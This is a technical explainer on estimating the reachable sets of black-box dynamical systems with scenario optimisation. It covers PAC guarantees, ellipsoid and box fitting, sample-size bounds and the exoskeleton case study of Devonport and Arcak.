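# Scenario optimisation for estimating the reachable sets of black-box dynamical systems

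## What is a reachable set, and what does a probabilistic guarantee about one say?

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that works out which states a dynamical system can reach. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time by some rule, such as a drone, a power grid or a motorised leg brace. Engineers use the analysis mostly to check safety, since a system is safe if it cannot reach a dangerous state. Classical methods start from the system's equations. Scenario optimisation gives a weaker result, but it works when the equations are missing or unusable. It takes a finite number of random runs, fits the smallest set of a chosen shape (such as an ellipsoid) around the results, and bounds the probability that another run will end outside that set. In 2020, *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* by Devonport and Arcak showed how to do this for a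 very general class of systems, and much of the later work builds on their set-up.

### A small example

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the system from outside, fixes what happens next. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use a test system whose state has just two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Multiplied out, their equations are

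$$x_1' = 0.95\,x_1 + 0.10\,x_2 - 0.162\tanh(x_1) + w_1$$
$$x_2' = -0.20\,x_1 + 0.85\,x_2 - 0.054\tanh(x_1) + w_2$$

The prime marks the value one step later, and tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out for large inputs, which makes the system nonlinear. The pair $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is the *disturbance*, an outside influence that nobody controls. It takes a new value at every step, with each component anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. The system starts somewhere in the *initial set*, the box with $x_1$ between −0.6 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between −0.45 and 0.45. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps considered, here 25, and a *trajectory* is one full run $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{25}$, where the subscripts now count steps. Many systems also take inputs, such as a steering command, which can be treated here just like disturbances.

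The *reachable set* at step $k$ contains every state the system can occupy at that step, over all starting points in the box and all allowed disturbances. In step 1, the largest upward disturbance takes a start at (−0.6, 0.45) to a second coordinate of about 0.58, above the box's maximum of 0.45. The largest first coordinate falls slightly, from 0.6 to about 0.578. The box becomes a skewed, slightly bent patch with edges blurred by the disturbance, and the next step transforms that patch in the same way.

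The sets for all steps from 0 to 25 together form the *reachable tube*. Usage varies, and Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, merge the sets over the time interval into a single union. Keeping them separate preserves more information, since a position that is dangerous at step 5 because another vehicle is there may be harmless at step 20.

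### Why nobody computes the set exactly

For many kinds of system, as Althoff and colleagues explain, no algorithm can always determine whether the system ever reaches a given state. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) proves this even for linear systems, where the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one plus an input, provided the inputs come from a finite union of affine subspaces (points, lines, planes and so on). Devonport and Arcak cite that result for the claim that exact reachable sets are unsolvable even for simple systems, but the theorem only concerns reaching a state with no limit on the number of steps. For a fixed number of steps, Fijalkow and colleagues note, the question reduces to a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

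Linear dynamics keep a convex set convex, meaning free of dents and holes. Nonlinear dynamics in general do not, and only a few steps into a 25-step horizon, the outline of the reachable set can have a shape that no short formula describes.

Model-based methods therefore compute an over-approximation, a somewhat larger set that certainly contains the true one. Set propagation passes a whole set of states through the equations step by step, enlarging the set wherever it has to simplify. If the result does not touch the unsafe region, this proves that no trajectory can enter that region. Hamilton–Jacobi methods solve a partial differential equation over the whole state space. They handle complicated nonlinear dynamics well, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables.

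Both families need the system's rule, usually written $f$, as an explicit formula. Set propagation has to bound the values of $f$ across a region, and the Hamilton–Jacobi equation contains a maximum, over all admissible inputs, of an expression involving $f$. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, consider a *black-box system*, where $f$ is unknown but one can submit a state and an input and observe the state a moment later. They study the backward problem of finding which starting states make failure inevitable, but the definition also applies here. Examples include a physical machine on a test bench, a neural network trained to imitate that machine and, in practice, a very large model in a simulation package, even though its equations exist.

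Sampling a black-box system gives a finite number of points, which cannot rule out a bad state between them unless the analyst has some extra fact, such as a limit on how quickly $f$ can vary (a Lipschitz constant). According to *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), one established family of data-driven methods needs a bound on the noise and, for nonlinear systems, a Lipschitz constant. Scenario optimisation needs neither, but its guarantee is probabilistic rather than certain.

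### From a simulator to a probability

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) distinguishes the smallest set containing all possible end states from a set that will contain a newly sampled end state with high probability. Here the analyst looks for the second kind of set. That probability is defined only once someone has chosen how to sample end states.

In Devonport and Arcak's construction, the analyst puts one probability distribution on the initial set and another on the disturbances, each giving some weight to every part of its set. For the small example, Pantazis and Chong choose uniform distributions for both. Each run then uses 52 random numbers, two for the starting point and two for each of the 25 disturbances. The simulator turns these into a trajectory, whose end state $Z$ is therefore random. The analyst doesn't need to know how the simulator works. The resulting distribution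 over trajectories is the *sampling distribution*, and each run drawn from it is a *scenario*.

The *support* of a random quantity is, roughly, the range of values it can take. Under mild conditions, such as end states that vary continuously with the starting point and the disturbances, the support of $Z$ is exactly the reachable set. The rest of the method relies on this fact, because it means that sampling $Z$ with the simulator gives us information about a set we cannot compute.

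The sampling distribution also gives each part of the reachable set a weight, and the weights can be very uneven. To reach the outermost states at step 25, the system needs a long series of disturbances that are all close to their limits and all push the right way. The chance that $w_1$ falls in the top tenth of its range ten times in a row is one in ten billion. A sample of a few thousand runs will almost never include these outermost states, and a set that leaves them out will score as nearly perfect. Whether that is acceptable depends on the source of the disturbances. It seems fine for random gusts, but not for an opponent who picks the disturbances.

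The score is the *violation probability*. For an estimated set $\hat R$,

$$V(\hat R) = P\{z \notin \hat R\},$$

the probability that a new run, drawn from the sampling distribution, ends outside $\hat R$. For a tube, a trajectory counts as a violation if it leaves the estimate at any step, even once. The *violation level* ε is a ceiling on $V$ that the analyst wants to establish, and Devonport and Arcak call a set with $V \le \varepsilon$ *ε-accurate*. Such a set need not contain the true reachable set, and it may well include states that the system can never occupy.

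A probabilistic guarantee is still useful for safety. If $\hat R$ does not overlap the unsafe region, any run that ends in the unsafe region must end outside $\hat R$, so the probability of an unsafe ending is at most $V$, and hence at most ε. If they do overlap, we can't conclude from the overlap whether the system is safe.

### One guarantee, read aloud

Nobody can observe $V$ directly, because it depends on the whole sampling distribution and the analyst has only a finite sample. That sample might also be a freak. If ten starting points are drawn uniformly from the box, there is a chance of about one in a thousand that all ten have a negative $x_1$, and a set fitted to those ten runs could be badly lopsided. With more runs such accidents become rarer, but they never become impossible. The *confidence parameter* β (some papers write δ) caps the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative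 that $V$ exceeds ε:

$$P^N\{V(\hat R) > \varepsilon\} \le \beta.$$

Here $P^N$ is the probability over the $N$ runs used for the fitting.

Devonport and Arcak's own application shows the thing with numbers in it. They examined a powered brace that helps a patient to stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six states, and twelve of its parameters depend on the patient's weight, which they let vary by 5%. They chose ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, for which their formula asks for 1,510 simulated runs, and fitted an ellipsoid to the states at each of three moments. Read aloud for one of those moments, the guarantee goes like this: *if someone draws 1,510 independent runs and fits the ellipsoid to them, then with probability at least 0.999999999 the result is an ellipsoid that a new run misses with probability at most 0.05.*

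The sentence contains two probabilities. The 0.05 concerns new trajectories, with the ellipsoid held fixed. The 0.999999999, the outer probability, concerns the 1,510 samples before they are drawn. If a billion laboratories followed the same recipe with their own random draws, each would get a slightly different ellipsoid with its own value of $V$, and on average at most one would have a $V$ above 0.05. *Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the outer probability as the chance that the data belong to the class of data sets informative enough to make the accuracy claim true.

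With probability at least 0.999999999, the sample yields a set with $V$ ≤ ε. This figure is often misread as the probability that the system stays inside the set. If $V$ is at the permitted 0.05, a patient who stands up 200 times would leave the ellipsoid about ten times, and the guarantee would still hold. Shrinking β to 10⁻¹² would not change this, because β concerns how the sample was drawn rather than how often the patient leaves the set. The two probabilities can be combined into a single, weaker statement. $V$ is at most ε except in cases with total probability at most β, where it is at most 1, so the overall chance that a fresh sample followed by a fresh run produces a miss is at most ε + β, here 0.050000001.

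The violation probability $V$ can be much smaller than its bound ε. Devonport and Arcak tested their three ellipsoids on 46,052 additional runs, and each ellipsoid contained between 99.27% and 99.71% of them. The real violation probabilities were therefore about half a percent, well below the guaranteed bound of 5%.

Statisticians call bounds of this two-layered form *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) concede in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that a control engineer may reasonably object to two layers of probability where conventional methods offer certainty. But Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) state in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that trajectory data alone cannot provide a stronger guarantee.

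### The problem one would like to solve

A low violation probability is trivial to get by itself. The entire plane has $V = 0$. The estimate has to be small as well, or it will overlap every unsafe region there is. If θ stands for the numbers that describe the set (five of them for an ellipse in the plane), the ideal problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{Vol}(\hat R(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\{z \in \hat R(\theta)\} \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

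The problem is to find the smallest set of the chosen shape with $V \le \varepsilon$. This is a *chance-constrained program*, meaning that the constraint only has to hold with a certain probability. An exact solution would typically leave out as much probability as the constraint allows. With ε = 0.05, it would exclude the 5% of outcomes that take the most volume to cover. These tend to be the most extreme outcomes, which are also the ones a safety engineer worries about.

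In general, nobody can solve this problem directly. *A Gradient Guided Diffusion Framework for Chance Constrained Programming* (2025) gives two reasons. First, checking the constraint for a single candidate set means evaluating a high-dimensional integral, which in the small example runs over all 52 random numbers, and for a black box nobody can write down the integrand. Second, the candidates that satisfy the constraint do not form a convex set, so a search that improves its answer step by step can get stuck. For example, suppose half of all end states lie at 0 on a line and half at 10, and an interval of length 2 has to contain at least half of them. An interval centred at 0 or at 10 satisfies the constraint, but one centred at the midpoint, 5, contains no end states.

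*Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) still describes chance-constrained programs as intractable outside special cases. According to the paper, the dominant workaround is to replace the probability with the share of sampled scenarios that satisfy the constraint, which leads to a large program with yes-or-no variables. Scenario optimisation is simpler because it imposes one ordinary constraint for each sampled run.

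### Which distribution, and which samples

Every probability above depends on the sampling distribution that the analyst chose, and two analysts can choose differently for the same system. Suppose the initial box of the small example is shrunk to 90% of its width in each direction. Under the uniform distribution, a starting point falls outside the smaller box with probability 0.19. If the starting point instead comes from the smaller box 99% of the time and from anywhere in the full box otherwise, that probability falls to 0.0019. The same estimate now appears a hundred times better, although the support and the reachable set are unchanged. If the real machine always starts near a corner, every start lies outside the smaller box and neither probability is very informative.

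In practice, the inputs used to collect data can easily differ from those the deployed system receives. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* gives the example of data that engineers recorded with exploratory inputs before designing the controller. A guarantee based on those runs applies only to the exploratory inputs, so extending it to the deployed system requires further argument.

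The samples must also be independent and all come from the same distribution. *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) explains that trajectories are independent if the starting states and disturbances are independent from one experiment to the next, and the dynamics, horizon and way of choosing inputs stay fixed. States *within* a trajectory may be strongly dependent, since the whole trajectory counts as one sample. These conditions are easy to meet with a simulator and a good random number generator. They take more care on hardware, where a motor that warms up over an afternoon can slightly change the system's dynamics. Segments cut from one long run do not meet the conditions either, because each begins where the last one stopped.

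## How does a scenario program turn sampled trajectories into a set?

Engineers often estimate a reachable set by running a simulator from random starting points and drawing a shape around the end points. Devonport and Arcak note that this can work well in practice but often comes without any guarantee. Their algorithm uses the same method and adds a rule for the number of runs and a theorem about the result.

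### The algorithm step by step

The basic version fits an ellipsoid, which Devonport and Arcak write as

$$\hat R(A,b) = \{x : \|Ax - b\| \le 1\}.$$

The bars stand for ordinary length, $b$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and $A$ is a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix that stretches or squeezes the state space along $n$ perpendicular directions. Applying $A$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1 centred at $b$, so the centre of the ellipsoid is $A^{-1}b$.

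The analyst starts by choosing ε and β. These fix the number of runs:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)\right\rceil, \qquad d = \frac{n(n+1)}{2} + n.$$

The formula comes from a general theorem about scenario programs. The number of parameters that describe the ellipsoid is $d$, with $n(n+1)/2$ free entries in the symmetric matrix $A$ and $n$ in $b$. For the two-state test system of Pantazis and Chong, $d$ is 5, and with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹ the analyst needs 814 runs.

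The analyst then simulates $N$ independent runs and records only the end state $z_i$ of each. Devonport and Arcak point out that independence rules out active learning, in which each new run depends on the results of earlier ones. An analyst who used the first 500 end states to aim the other 314 runs at the edge of the reachable set might well estimate the set better, but the theorem would no longer apply.

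A solver then finds the $A$ and $b$ that

$$\text{minimise } -\log\det A \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|Az_i - b\| \le 1, \quad i = 1, \dots, N.$$

Each constraint requires one sampled end state to lie in the ellipsoid. The matrix $A$ maps the ellipsoid onto the unit ball and multiplies volumes by $\det A$, so the ellipsoid's volume is that of the unit ball divided by $\det A$, and lowering $-\log\det A$ shrinks it. Devonport and Arcak also allow other norms (ways of measuring length), which give other shapes. The same formula holds for any norm if the unit ball is measured in that norm, so $-\log\det A$ tracks volume exactly in those cases too, although they treat it as only a proxy.

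The algorithm returns $A$ and $b$. The optimisation problem does not contain ε or β, which are used only to determine $N$.

A solution does not always exist. If every end state of a three-dimensional system lies in one plane, $A$ can stretch the direction perpendicular to that plane without limit, and the set's volume approaches zero without reaching a minimum. Devonport's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the Statistical Foundation of Data-driven Control* (2023), avoids this by confining $A$ and $b$ to a bounded region in advance.

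The fitted ellipsoid is never larger than the smallest ellipsoid around the whole reachable set, which also contains all the samples, but it can be much smaller. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005), which introduced this kind of program, constructs an extreme case. The best achievable value of its objective is 1,000,000 if every possible case counts, and 0 if the analyst may ignore cases with a total probability slightly above one in a million. The counterpart for reachable sets is a system that ends near 0 except in one run out of a million, when it ends a million units away. A sample of 1,510 runs has about a 0.15% chance of including the exception. Without it, the solver returns a tiny set around 0, and the guarantee for that set is still correct.

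### Why nonlinear dynamics do not make the fitting harder

Unlike the chance-constrained problem, this program is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. This holds however nonlinear the simulator is, because each $z_i$ is already a fixed vector when the solver starts, and the only unknowns are $A$ and $b$. The expression $Az_i - b$ is linear in these unknowns, so its length is convex in them, and the allowed choices of $A$ and $b$ form a convex set. The objective, $-\log\det A$, is also convex.

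The choice of $A$ and $b$ as unknowns matters because other descriptions of the same ellipsoid can make the constraints non-convex. In one dimension the ellipsoid is an interval, which we could describe by its centre $c$ and a number $p$ equal to one over the squared half-width. The interval then contains an end state $z$ if $p(z-c)^2 \le 1$. For $z = 0$, both $(c,p) = (1,1)$ and $(0.5,4)$ satisfy this condition, but halfway between them, at $(0.75,2.5)$, the left side is about 1.41 and the interval misses the point. The set of allowed $(c,p)$ is therefore not convex. With $a$ and $b$ as the unknowns, the condition is $|az - b| \le 1$. The same two intervals are $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(2,1)$, and the halfway choice $(1.5,1)$ still contains the point.

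Devonport's thesis includes a test on the Lorenz system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos because tiny differences at the start grow until two runs are very different. The runs could start anywhere in a cube of side 1 and lasted until time 100. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, computing the ellipsoid required 941 runs and took 70 seconds on a laptop, including simulation.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) remark in *The scenario approach for systems and control design* that generalising from seen to unseen cases needs some structure to link the two, and that their theorem uses only convexity. The program must be convex in its unknowns. Devonport and Arcak wrote in 2020 that the estimated sets must also be convex, but the thesis drops that condition and even builds estimates out of separate cells. Dietrich and colleagues accordingly write the program for any set of the form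 $g(z,\theta) \le 0$, where θ lists the unknowns and $g$ is convex in θ.

### Why disturbances do not enter the count

The formula for $N$ depends on the system only through $d$, which is set by the state dimension $n$ and the chosen shape. Each run produces one end state and one constraint, whether it uses 12 random numbers or 52. A systematic grid with three values for each of 12 uncertain parameters already takes 531,441 runs, and one with two values for each of the 52 random numbers in the system of Pantazis and Chong would take about 4.5 quadrillion. Calafiore and Campi compared the method with gridding when they introduced it, and added that their bound on the number of samples holds for any probability distribution, even an unknown one.

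However, the fitted set can cover a smaller fraction of the reachable set as the number of disturbances grows. Consider a system whose end state is the sum of 12 independent disturbances, each uniform between −1 and 1. The reachable set runs from −12 to 12, and the standard deviation of the end state is 2. With 48 disturbances, the reachable set runs from −48 to 48, but the standard deviation is only 4. An interval fitted to several hundred runs extends roughly three standard deviations to either side, so with the same $N$ and the same guarantee, it covers about half of the reachable set in the first system and about a quarter in the second.

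### The box, worked by hand

Computing an ellipsoid takes a solver, but the program can be solved by hand when $A$ is diagonal, with entries $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and length is measured by the largest absolute coordinate. The set is then a box with sides parallel to the axes. The constraint for an end state $z$ becomes $|a_j z_j - b_j| \le 1$ for each coordinate $j$, and the objective becomes $-\log a_1 - \dots - \log a_n$. No term mixes two coordinates, so the program splits into $n$ separate problems. Each is to find the shortest interval containing the $N$ sampled values of one coordinate, which runs from the smallest value to the largest.

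Suppose six runs of a two-state system end at

(0.10, 0.40), (−0.20, 0.10), (0.30, −0.10), (0.50, 0.20), (0.00, −0.20) and (0.20, 0.05).

The first coordinates range from −0.20 to 0.50 and the second from −0.20 to 0.40, so the box is 0.7 wide and 0.6 high, with area 0.42 and centre (0.15, 0.10). The program's parameters are $a_1 = 2/0.7 \approx 2.857$, $a_2 = 2/0.6 \approx 3.333$, $b_1 = 0.15 \times 2.857 \approx 0.429$ and $b_2 = 0.10 \times 3.333 \approx 0.333$. For the fourth point, $2.857 \times 0.50 - 0.429 = 1$, so it lies on the right-hand edge.

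The thesis's box algorithm returns the midpoint of the box as $b$, but the set it defines has its centre at $A^{-1}b$, so code that follows the thesis literally would misplace the box. In the example, $b = (0.15, 0.10)$ would put the centre at (0.0525, 0.03) and the right-hand edge at about 0.40, leaving the fourth point outside.

Four of the six points, called the *support scenarios*, determine the box. Deleting (0.50, 0.20) moves the right-hand edge in to 0.30 and reduces the area to 0.30, while deleting (0.30, −0.10) or (0.20, 0.05) changes nothing. A box in the plane never has more than four support scenarios. Limits of this kind make formulas for $N$ possible.

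A box has only $2n$ unknowns, so $d$ falls from $n(n+1)/2 + n$ to $2n$. In two dimensions this only reduces the number of runs from 814 to 783, but $d$ grows with the square of $n$ for the ellipsoid and in proportion to $n$ for the box. The box also needs no optimisation software, because a program can keep a running minimum and maximum for each coordinate and discard each end state after updating them. Using the Euclidean norm instead of the maximum norm with a diagonal $A$ gives an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. This ellipsoid needs the same number of runs as the box, but computing it requires a solver.

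### The exoskeleton study

Devonport and Arcak tried both kinds of ellipsoid on the powered leg brace, a problem they took from *Reachability Analysis for Robustness Evaluation of the Sit-To-Stand Movement* (Narvaez-Aroche, Arcak, Packard and colleagues, 2018). The brace and its user are modelled as a robot with three rigid links (shanks, thighs and torso). The six states are the angles of the ankle, knee and hip joints and their rates of change. The 12 uncertain parameters are the mass, length, moment of inertia and centre of mass of each link. A 5% change in body weight, for example, lets the torso's mass vary between 42.3 and 46.8 kg. A feedback controller steers the body along a planned path, and the question is whether the user could end up in an unsafe state, such as a fall.

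Devonport and Arcak treated the 12 parameters as disturbances that stay constant during a run, and drew them uniformly from their ranges. A free ellipsoid in six dimensions has $d$ = 21 + 6 = 27, which is why 1,510 runs were needed. An axis-aligned ellipsoid has $d$ = 12 and needs 1,036 runs at the same ε and β. The last three columns give the share of the 46,052 test runs that ended inside the ellipsoid.

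| Shape | Runs | Simulation | Fitting | Start | 1.75 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free ellipsoid | 1,510 | 1 h 16 min | 23.6 s | 0.9971 | 0.9927 | 0.9964 |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid | 1,036 | 52 min | 14.1 s | 0.9977 | 0.9971 | 0.9961 |

The optimisation took about half a percent of the total time. Each run took about three seconds on a single processor thread, and since the runs are independent, a hundred processors could do all 1,510 in about a minute. When the simulator is slow, the total time depends mainly on $N$, so a shape with fewer unknowns saves much more time by reducing the number of runs than by speeding up the solver.

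Testing took far more computing than fitting. At three seconds a run, the 46,052 test runs would take about 38 hours on the same thread. That many runs ensure, with confidence 0.9999, that measured coverage exceeds true coverage by no more than 0.01. At that confidence, the lowest figure in the table, 0.9927, means a true coverage of at least 0.9827. The two shapes cover almost the same probability. Devonport and Arcak give no volumes, so the table cannot show how much space the axis-aligned ellipsoid wastes.

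The only randomness in the model is in its parameters, so a new run represents a new body, not a new attempt by the same person. Drawing the parameters uniformly from 12 separate ranges also produces combinations that no single weight change would cause, such as a heavier torso with lighter thighs. The 5% is therefore a share of the combinations drawn this way, not a share of patients.

The entry for the start is also puzzling. In the original problem, every run begins at rest in the same seated position, so the six angles and rates are identical across runs and only the position of the centre of mass varies with the body's dimensions. If Devonport and Arcak kept that starting position, all the samples of the six states would coincide there, and the ellipsoid problem would have no minimiser. They do not explain how they fitted an ellipsoid at that time.

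Narvaez-Aroche and colleagues' own analysis had taken 5.9 hours on four processor cores. The comparison somewhat favours the scenario method, since they computed boxes at 351 moments instead of three, and for the controller's forces as well as the motion. But they also needed the model's equations to work out how sensitive each state is to each parameter. Because they estimated the limits of those sensitivities from 500 sampled bodies, they conceded that their boxes might not always be true over-approximations. Only the scenario method quantifies the risk that comes from relying on samples, as both analyses do.

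### Where the method came from

The scenario approach began as a way to design things that must work under uncertainty, such as a controller that must perform well enough for every possible value of some unknown parameters. Each value adds a constraint, and there are infinitely many values, which makes even a convex problem difficult to solve, as Campi, Garatti and Prandini note. In 2005, Calafiore and Campi proposed drawing $N$ values at random and keeping only their constraints. Their 2006 paper, *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied the idea to a wide class of control problems. In a later tutorial example, Campi and colleagues drew 5,206 versions of a noisy system with uncertain coefficients and designed one compensator for all the sampled versions. With confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, it keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 for at least 99% of all possible versions. Devonport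 and Arcak applied the approach to reachable sets by treating the set as the design and the end state as the uncertain value.

The first formula for $N$, $d/(\varepsilon\beta) - 1$, would have been useless for the exoskeleton, because with 27 unknowns and the same ε and β it gives 540 billion runs. Confidence levels like 10⁻⁹ became practical only with later versions, in which β appears inside a logarithm. Calafiore and Campi already recommended checking the solution afterwards on a large fresh sample, which needs no further optimisation. Devonport and Arcak did this with 46,052 test runs.

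Several groups had applied scenarios to reachability problems before 2020, and nearly all of them assumed linear dynamics. *Voronoi Partition-based Scenario Reduction for Fast Sampling-based Stochastic Reachability Computation* (Sartipizadeh, Vinod and colleagues, 2018) considers linear systems with a random disturbance added at each step. It computes the highest probability with which a controller can keep the state in a safe region and bring it to a target, and groups similar scenarios into cells to save computing time. Devonport and Arcak also list work on energy fluctuations in a small power grid, prediction errors in a controller for linear systems, and aircraft that must avoid each other in unknown winds. These studies mostly aimed to design a controller for a system of known type, whereas Devonport and Arcak wanted to describe a system about which they assumed almost nothing.

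In 2019, Devonport and Arcak published a simpler Monte Carlo method that estimates an interval around the reachable set. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing how far users can control generative AI models, builds a comparison on this method and states that the interval contains the true reachable set with probability 1 − δ. This claim is too strong, because the interval only has to contain some set that has probability 1 − ε under the definitions that *GenCtrl* quotes from the 2019 paper.

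In the same year as Devonport and Arcak's algorithm, *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also applied scenarios to black-box systems. Its method samples random starting states and times, records the system's output at those times, and solves a linear program that fits a formula for the output and a margin of error around it. This gives a prediction for each starting state and time, whereas Devonport and Arcak's algorithm gives one set for all starting states at a single time. The linear program need not grow with the size of the system, which makes the method attractive for large systems. The method assumes noise-free measurements, which are easy to get from a simulator but not from a physical machine.

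## How many trajectories are needed?

In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), Campi and Garatti worked out how many runs a scenario program with $d$ unknowns needs. The 1,510 runs for the exoskeleton follow from their theorem, which reduces to a short calculation when there is a single unknown.

### One unknown

Suppose an engineer fixes the centre of a ball in advance, perhaps at the state where the system should end, and uses the data only to choose the radius $r$. Run $i$ ends at a distance $r_i$ from the centre. The scenario program minimises $r$ subject to $r \ge r_i$ for all $N$ runs, so its solution is the largest of the $N$ distances.

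If the distances vary continuously, there is a distance $q$ that a new run exceeds with probability exactly ε. The ball has $V > \varepsilon$ only if its radius is smaller than $q$, which happens only if all $N$ runs ended closer to the centre than $q$. Each run does so with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the runs are independent, so

$$P^N\{V > \varepsilon\} = (1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

This is at most β when

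$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln(1/(1-\varepsilon))}.$$

For ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹ the right-hand side is 404.02, so the engineer needs 405 runs. Exact ties between distances can only lower the probability of failure. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, give the same formula for estimating a finished design's worst-case performance from samples.

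This argument does not depend on the state dimension, so a ball with a fixed centre needs 405 runs in two dimensions or in a hundred. But the ball may fit very poorly if the system ends up far from the chosen centre. If the same runs are also used to choose the centre, the argument fails because there is no single $q$. The solver picks the ball that best suits this sample from infinitely many candidates. Each additional unknown gives the solver more freedom to fit the sample, so the analyst needs more runs.

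### At most d support scenarios

Support scenarios are the runs whose removal would change the solution, and their number measures this freedom. Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program in $d$ unknowns has at most $d$ of them.

The proof is easiest to follow with two unknowns and a linear objective. Every candidate solution is then a point in the plane, every run allows a convex region of candidates, and the solution $x^*$ is the best point that lies in all the regions. Suppose three runs were support scenarios. Deleting run 1 would give a better point $x_1$, which satisfies every constraint except that of run 1. Deleting run 2 or run 3 would likewise give better points $x_2$ and $x_3$. The segments from $x^*$ to these three points all cross the straight line of points whose objective value is better than that of $x^*$ by a small enough fixed amount.

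The three crossing points lie on one line, so one of them, say the one on the segment to $x_2$, lies between the other two. It satisfies the constraints of all runs except possibly run 2, because both ends of its segment do and the regions are convex. The other two crossing points satisfy the constraint of run 2, so the point between them does too. This point satisfies every constraint and has a better objective value than $x^*$, which contradicts $x^*$ being the solution. With $d$ unknowns there are $d+1$ crossing points in a flat space of dimension $d-1$, and Calafiore and Campi reach the same contradiction by repeating the step.

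The ellipsoid's objective, $-\log\det A$, is convex but not linear. Adding an unknown can make any convex objective linear, which would give 28 unknowns for the exoskeleton, but Calafiore and Campi show that the extra unknown need not count in their own bound.

The limit can be lower than $d$. Grammatico (2016) points out that the sample size depends on Helly's dimension, which never exceeds the number of unknowns, and derives smaller values for programs with certain kinds of structure. This does not reduce the sample size for the ellipsoid, because the smallest ellipse around a set of points in the plane has five unknowns and can take five points to determine.

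### The average violation

The limit on support scenarios leads to a bound on the average of $V$. Suppose we draw $N+1$ runs and, for each run in turn, fit the set to the other $N$ and check whether the omitted run falls outside it. A run can fall outside only if including it would have changed the solution, so it must be a support scenario of the program with all $N+1$ runs. There are at most $d$ of those, so at most $d$ of the $N+1$ runs fall outside when omitted. In the six-run box of the previous section, four of the six do.

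Each check amounts to fitting a set to $N$ random runs and then trying one new run. The average violation probability is therefore

$$E[V] \le \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) derive the same bound from conformal prediction, a method that adjusts a set until it covers enough samples.

For the exoskeleton's 1,510 runs, the bound is 27/1,511, or 1.8%, compared with 5% from adding ε and β. It limits the probability that, after drawing a fresh sample of 1,510 runs and computing the set from it, one more run falls outside that set. To keep this probability to at most 5%, 539 runs would be enough.

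But $V$ can be small on average and still be large for some samples. In a program that always has the full $d$ support scenarios, 539 runs give a set with $V$ above 5% nearly half the time. Calafiore and Campi used Markov's inequality to turn the average into a statement about individual samples. The probability that a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ exceeds ε is at most $m/\varepsilon$. This step needs no further information about $V$, but it puts β in the denominator of the formula for $N$, which is why their first formula required so many runs.

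### The full distribution of V

Campi and Garatti found the whole distribution of $V$, not only its average. Their theorem states that

$$P^N\{V > \varepsilon\} \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than $d$ of the $N$ runs fall in a region of probability $\varepsilon$. For $d = 1$ it equals $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the calculation for the ball.

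The two sides are equal for a *fully supported* program, one that has exactly $d$ support scenarios with probability 1. The proof for this case starts by asking which $d$ of the $N$ runs are the support scenarios. There are $\binom{N}{d}$ possible groups, all equally likely. Runs 1 to $d$ form the group if the solution fitted to them alone already satisfies the constraints of all the others. If that small solution has violation probability α, this happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^{N-d}$. Nobody knows α in advance, but it has some distribution $F$. One of the groups must be the right one, so their probabilities add up to 1:

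$$\binom{N}{d}\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{N-d}\,dF(\alpha) = 1.$$

This equation holds for every $N \ge d$, always with the same $F$, since $F$ concerns only $d$ runs. Together these infinitely many equations leave only one possibility, $F(\alpha) = \alpha^d$. To find the probability that $V$ exceeds ε, one counts only the cases with α above ε:

$$P^N\{V > \varepsilon\} = \binom{N}{d}\int_\varepsilon^1 (1-\alpha)^{N-d}\,d\,\alpha^{d-1}\,d\alpha.$$

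Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem.

The system's dynamics and the sampling distribution do not appear in these equations. Two fully supported programs with the same $d$ and $N$ therefore have the same distribution of $V$, even if one concerns a drone and the other a power grid. That distribution is a beta distribution with mean $d/(N+1)$.

If the program has fewer than $d$ support scenarios, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution to a ball in the space of unknowns until it touches the boundaries of $d$ constraints. The ball is at least as likely to violate a new constraint as the solution at its centre, so the bound for the ball also holds for the solution. Several constraints can touch the ball at once, which may bring the total above $d$. The proof then shifts every constraint by a small random amount and lets the shifts shrink to zero.

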